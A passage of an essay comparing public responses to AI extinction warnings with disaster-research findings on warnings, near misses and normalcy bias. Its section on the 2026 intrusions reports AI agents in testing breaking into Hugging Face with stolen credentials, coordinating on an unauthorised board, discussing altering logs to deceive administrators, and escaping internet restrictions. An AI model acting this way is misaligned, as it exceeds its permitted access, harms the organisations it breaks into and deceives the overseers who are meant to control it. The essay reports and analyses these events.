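The experiments measured concern, so they cover only the early stages of the PADM. Based on the tornado experiment by Sutton and colleagues, a follow-up could add a specific action to the warning, such as supporting a named bill, and count how many participants contacted their representative. If the added instruction made no difference, not knowing what to do would be a less convincing explanation for the public's inaction.

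Surveys are also inconsistent on whether people more familiar with AI worry about it more. MarketingProfs reports that concern about extinction was 36% overall and 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which people who use AI a lot worried about it less. Harmless daily use might reassure people, as quiet years behind a levee do, or people who are already optimistic might use AI more.

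### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. According to Antena 3, the agents used stolen login credentials to gain administrator access and discussed altering activity logs to deceive human administrators.

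Anthropic disclosed later that month that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

Both companies had near misses in one sense, since the agents got into real systems and could have done much more damage. It is harder to say whether either event came close to a catastrophe. In the hurricane experiments, everyone knew what would have happened if the storm had not turned, but nobody has shown that the July attack could have killed people with slightly worse luck. The attack is more like the earthquakes at Nevado del Ruiz than a hurricane that just missed, because its importance depends on whether a larger danger is developing.

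People drew both lessons Dillon described. Christiano treated the attack as a vulnerable near miss, arguing that these agents had shown little interest in people but that later ones might see people as an obstacle. Someone who saw it as a resilient near miss could point out that OpenAI contained the agents and that no ordinary person is known to have been harmed. The attack drew little public attention until Coxon resigned.

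### What companies and governments did

Companies reacted more strongly to the intrusions than they had to any open letter. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training and testing. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned release of its next model, according to Reuters. The companies took expensive steps, but OpenAI decided when each of its pauses began and could decide when to end it.

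President Donald Trump said in September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the competition over AI. He later called the warnings a "hoax" and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors.

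| Response | Legally binding? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No |
| California's frontier AI law, from January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, once in effect |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill, not a law |

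The two state laws mainly require developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This could help officials notice a danger early, but it does not require anyone to stop development in response. The last item in the table, a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

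The European delay is weaker evidence of complacency than it seems, because the postponed duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the risk of systems escaping human control. Separate EU rules requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks had already taken effect in August 2025.

### Three predictions from disaster research

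Disaster research suggests that people who receive a frightening warning look for confirmation, wait for visible signs of danger, and do little unless someone gives them a clear step to take.

There are signs of the first. The News International's *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity’s future* (2026) describes people's mothers texting to ask whether the story was "truth or hysteria". This is ordinary milling, though a journalist's opening line does not show how common it was. Checking was less useful than in a flood, when a resident can phone a neighbour upstream to learn whether the water has arrived. Readers of the Guardian's analysis of the warnings found some experts who took them seriously and others who called such scenarios a distraction.

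The record on visible signs is mixed. Jain reports that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits the prediction. The Hugging Face attack was also a visible sign, but it attracted less public attention than one employee's resignation. In PADM terms, a social cue had more influence than an environmental one, perhaps because people often hear about hacking and cannot tell an alarming attack from a routine one. Companies, which could see what the agents had done, did respond to the attack.

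The third prediction fits best. People have few ways to act against extinction, but they can oppose a data centre at a scheduled local meeting where a vote is held. The Pulse of NH reports that 72% would oppose one in their own community, and Marketplace reports that opposition to data centres is hardening across party lines. However, residents also object for other reasons, such as noise and electricity prices, so their opposition does not show what people worried about extinction would do if they had a clear step to take.

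All three patterns would also appear if most people did not believe the warnings very strongly. Pollsters could help separate the explanations by asking people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and then asking the same people what they have done about it.

### Sincere but wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that public calm is reasonable. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will resemble electricity or the internet in being very important but still a tool that people can keep under control.

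They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products happen at different speeds. Because firms and public bodies adopt new technology slowly, they expect the largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to find and fix problems. They also expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

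After Coxon's resignation, they objected that commentators treated the people raising the alarm as either right or dishonest. They thought the warnings were sincere but mistaken, and bad for safety. They agreed that governments spend too little on preventing pandemics and large cyberattacks, but argued that predictions of extinction draw attention away from these dangers.

This is a serious argument because it considers the harm that acting could do. If halting development concentrates power in a few companies or governments, an unnecessary halt does far more harm than an unnecessary night in a shelter. The argument is weakest where it infers limited danger from slow adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test and no customer had adopted them, so slow adoption would not have prevented the attack. Defenders of the argument could reply that OpenAI contained the attack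 without a catastrophe.

Other critics think the people giving the warnings are biased themselves. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, a risk analyst at Harvard, who says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is almost the reverse of normalcy bias. He thinks AI causes great concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, says too many thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. A long-held belief can still be correct, but Korman's point is a good reason to ask what evidence would have changed these thinkers' minds.

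### Commercial interest and incentives

Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy for some of the people making them. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors more than the companies asking for them. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, suggested in WUWM's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that companies may prefer to discuss catastrophe rather than surveillance or environmental damage.

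Marketing is unlikely to explain all of the warnings. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in Anthropic vested, and Hinton and Bengio do not run companies that sell AI models. Marketing is a more plausible motive for executives, but even a self-serving warning can be true. An oil company that warns of a shortage may profit from higher prices and still be right.

Incentives can also explain why someone would issue a sincere warning and keep building. Suppose an executive believes her company's work adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. She expects that if the company stopped, its rivals would take over most of the work and add 0.9 points instead. Stopping alone would lower the risk by only 0.1 points and might ruin the company. She could believe the danger is serious, refuse to stop alone, and ask for an agreement that binds everyone, without contradicting herself.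 Amodei's call for coordination fits this reasoning, and Trump applied it to countries in his reply about winning.

The same reasoning is easy to abuse because it lets every company blame the others. An executive has a strong interest in believing that if her company stopped, rivals would do almost all of the same work. Véliz compares the situation to the 2008 financial crisis because the people making the decisions are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. If she is right, the main problem is who makes the decisions, and more public warnings would do little to fix it.

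### Where the comparison with disasters fails

AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether AI poses much danger at all, whereas forecasters on the Ahr disagreed by a few metres about the peak of one flood.

| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A study with 89 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | An AI catastrophe that kills most people by 2200 | 30.5% |
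| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity, no date given | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within ten years | over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% |

The Irish Times reports the first two estimates. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction, but mostly on questions that are settled within a few years. They also made these estimates in 2022, before most of the progress that alarmed the others. Spread evenly over the years, 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, while 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, roughly two hundred times as much. Véliz concludes that the forecasters are "clueless", which may be true, but the risk could still be large even if they can't estimate it.

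Omer and Alon's definition of normalcy bias requires that people underestimate the danger. Nobody can show that the public does this with AI, because there is no agreed probability of catastrophe. People who call the public complacent, or the warners hysterical, are assuming they know whether the warners are right.

A useful flood warning also includes a place, a time and an action. The AI warnings cover the whole world, so nobody can evacuate, and the predicted dates range from months to decades away. The mechanism is also in dispute. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Broad and Metz that he would worry far more about a virus escaping a laboratory than about an AI escaping one.

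Some of the people warning of AI catastrophe are building the technology they warn about, which was not true of the volcanologists at Nevado del Ruiz or of those who gave warnings in the other earlier cases. This gives listeners a reason to doubt them, but it also means that they can reduce the danger in a way nobody else can, by slowing their own work. A warning can also change what AI companies do, whereas it cannot stop a river from flooding. If the companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, the outcome will not show whether the warning worked or there was never any danger.

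Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. If someone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.005%, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their probability for the 1% figure only from 50% to about 47%. The most urgent forecasts are easier to test. If the person were instead evenly split between a view that gives a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years and one that gives almost none, three years without a takeover should lower their probability for the first view from 50% to about 33%.
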